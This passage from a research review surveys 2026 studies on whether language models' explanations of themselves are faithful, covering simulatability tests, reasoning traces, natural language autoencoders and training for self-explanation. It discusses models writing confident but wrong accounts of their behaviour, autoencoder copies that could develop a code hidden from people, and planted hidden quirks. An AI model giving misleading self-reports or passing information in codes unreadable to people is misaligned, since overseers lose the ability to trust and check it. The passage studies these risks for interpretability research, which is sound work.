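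About 6% to 8% of explanations from the leading commercial models led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for the smallest model tested.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

| Family of models | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
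|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But an outsider's explanation provides roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The predictors may therefore mostly be learning how language models in general reason about such cases, which would help with prediction but reveal little about one model's peculiarities.

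These results are consistent with the earlier ones on self-generated counterfactuals. A model may correctly explain that blood pressure influenced its diagnosis without knowing at what value the diagnosis would change. The 2026 study tests the first kind of knowledge, but finding a minimal counterfactual requires the second.

### Fluency, reasoning traces and rewording

Making an explanation read better doesn't necessarily make it more useful for predicting a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

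| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential words, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The fluent version may have lost information, because the language model that wrote it had to fit the evidence into one concise sentence. The comparison shows that fluency doesn't make up for missing content, not that fluency does harm.

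Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions the most, partly because it contains information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the office was founded. Reasoning by Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points, but it also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

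Mayne and colleagues also reached the same conclusions when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. The readers in both studies were language models, so neither study shows whether a person could follow the traces.

The stability of written explanations is harder to judge. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, and that removing a comma can change its answer. The tendency to write counterfactuals that are either too distant or unsuccessful persisted across 20 rewordings of each request, though researchers tested this on only one model. The gains in the 2026 study also persisted when the prompts changed. These checks show that average results are stable, but they don't establish that a particular explanation keeps its meaning.

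When a model's input is reworded, checking whether the two explanations lead readers to the same predictions would be a better test of robustness than comparing their wording, because different words can express the same reason. As with attributions, a correct explanation should change if the rewording changes what the model relies on.

### Text that describes a model's internal states

Some explanations come from the numbers inside the model, called activations, instead of from the model's own account. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of a language model. One turns an activation h into a short English description, and the other uses only that description to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

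‖h − ĥ‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this objective rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, even if they are false. Suppose the first copy writes "the user is angry" whenever the activation represents a question about law. The second copy can learn this code and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but a human reader would be misled.

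The training objective also doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so two copies trained only on it could develop a code that carries information between them but is meaningless to people. To reduce this risk, the developers first train the describing copy on ordinary summaries, then penalise it for drifting from that style. Šekrst and Geld don't report that such a code developed. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, but this figure doesn't measure what share of the descriptions was true.

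The descriptions can still be partly accurate. Researchers changed a planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered the model's activations to match. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the activations influence the choice of word, although Šekrst and Geld argue that similar tests cannot establish that an activation is a "belief".

A test of prediction gave less encouraging results. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to discover its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining a program that picks random numbers, and in 26 of 30 attempts it gave their range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the system renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made this mistake in 1 of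 30 attempts.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Neither natural language autoencoders nor two other tools that read activations improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, perhaps because a planted quirk stands out more than an ordinary cause in the prompt.

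### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a source not used in training, and became about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which had seen only the conversation. Two small models learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own, so there was no sign of privileged self-knowledge. This differs from the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but the tests used different models and tasks.

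A yes-or-no answer helps only someone who has already thought of the right edit. Open-ended explanations could reveal causes nobody had considered, but explanations from models trained to write them helped weak models predict behaviour and misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. The explanations used for training cited specific experiments and were probably wrong in places, so the models may have learned to sound specific without learning to tell when they were right.

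Other methods reward correct explanations more directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for mentioning a factor only if changing that factor would change its decision. Models trained this way could still do well only on the kinds of factor used in training. Karvonen and colleagues report that one earlier method gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted hints in the questions, but only 2 on more general questions.

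*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour. "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would score highly if it were true, even though the policy is bad, because a reader could tell exactly when the model would refuse. But if the simulator is another language model, training on this score rewards explanations that help language models. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped the human participants much less than they helped the language models.
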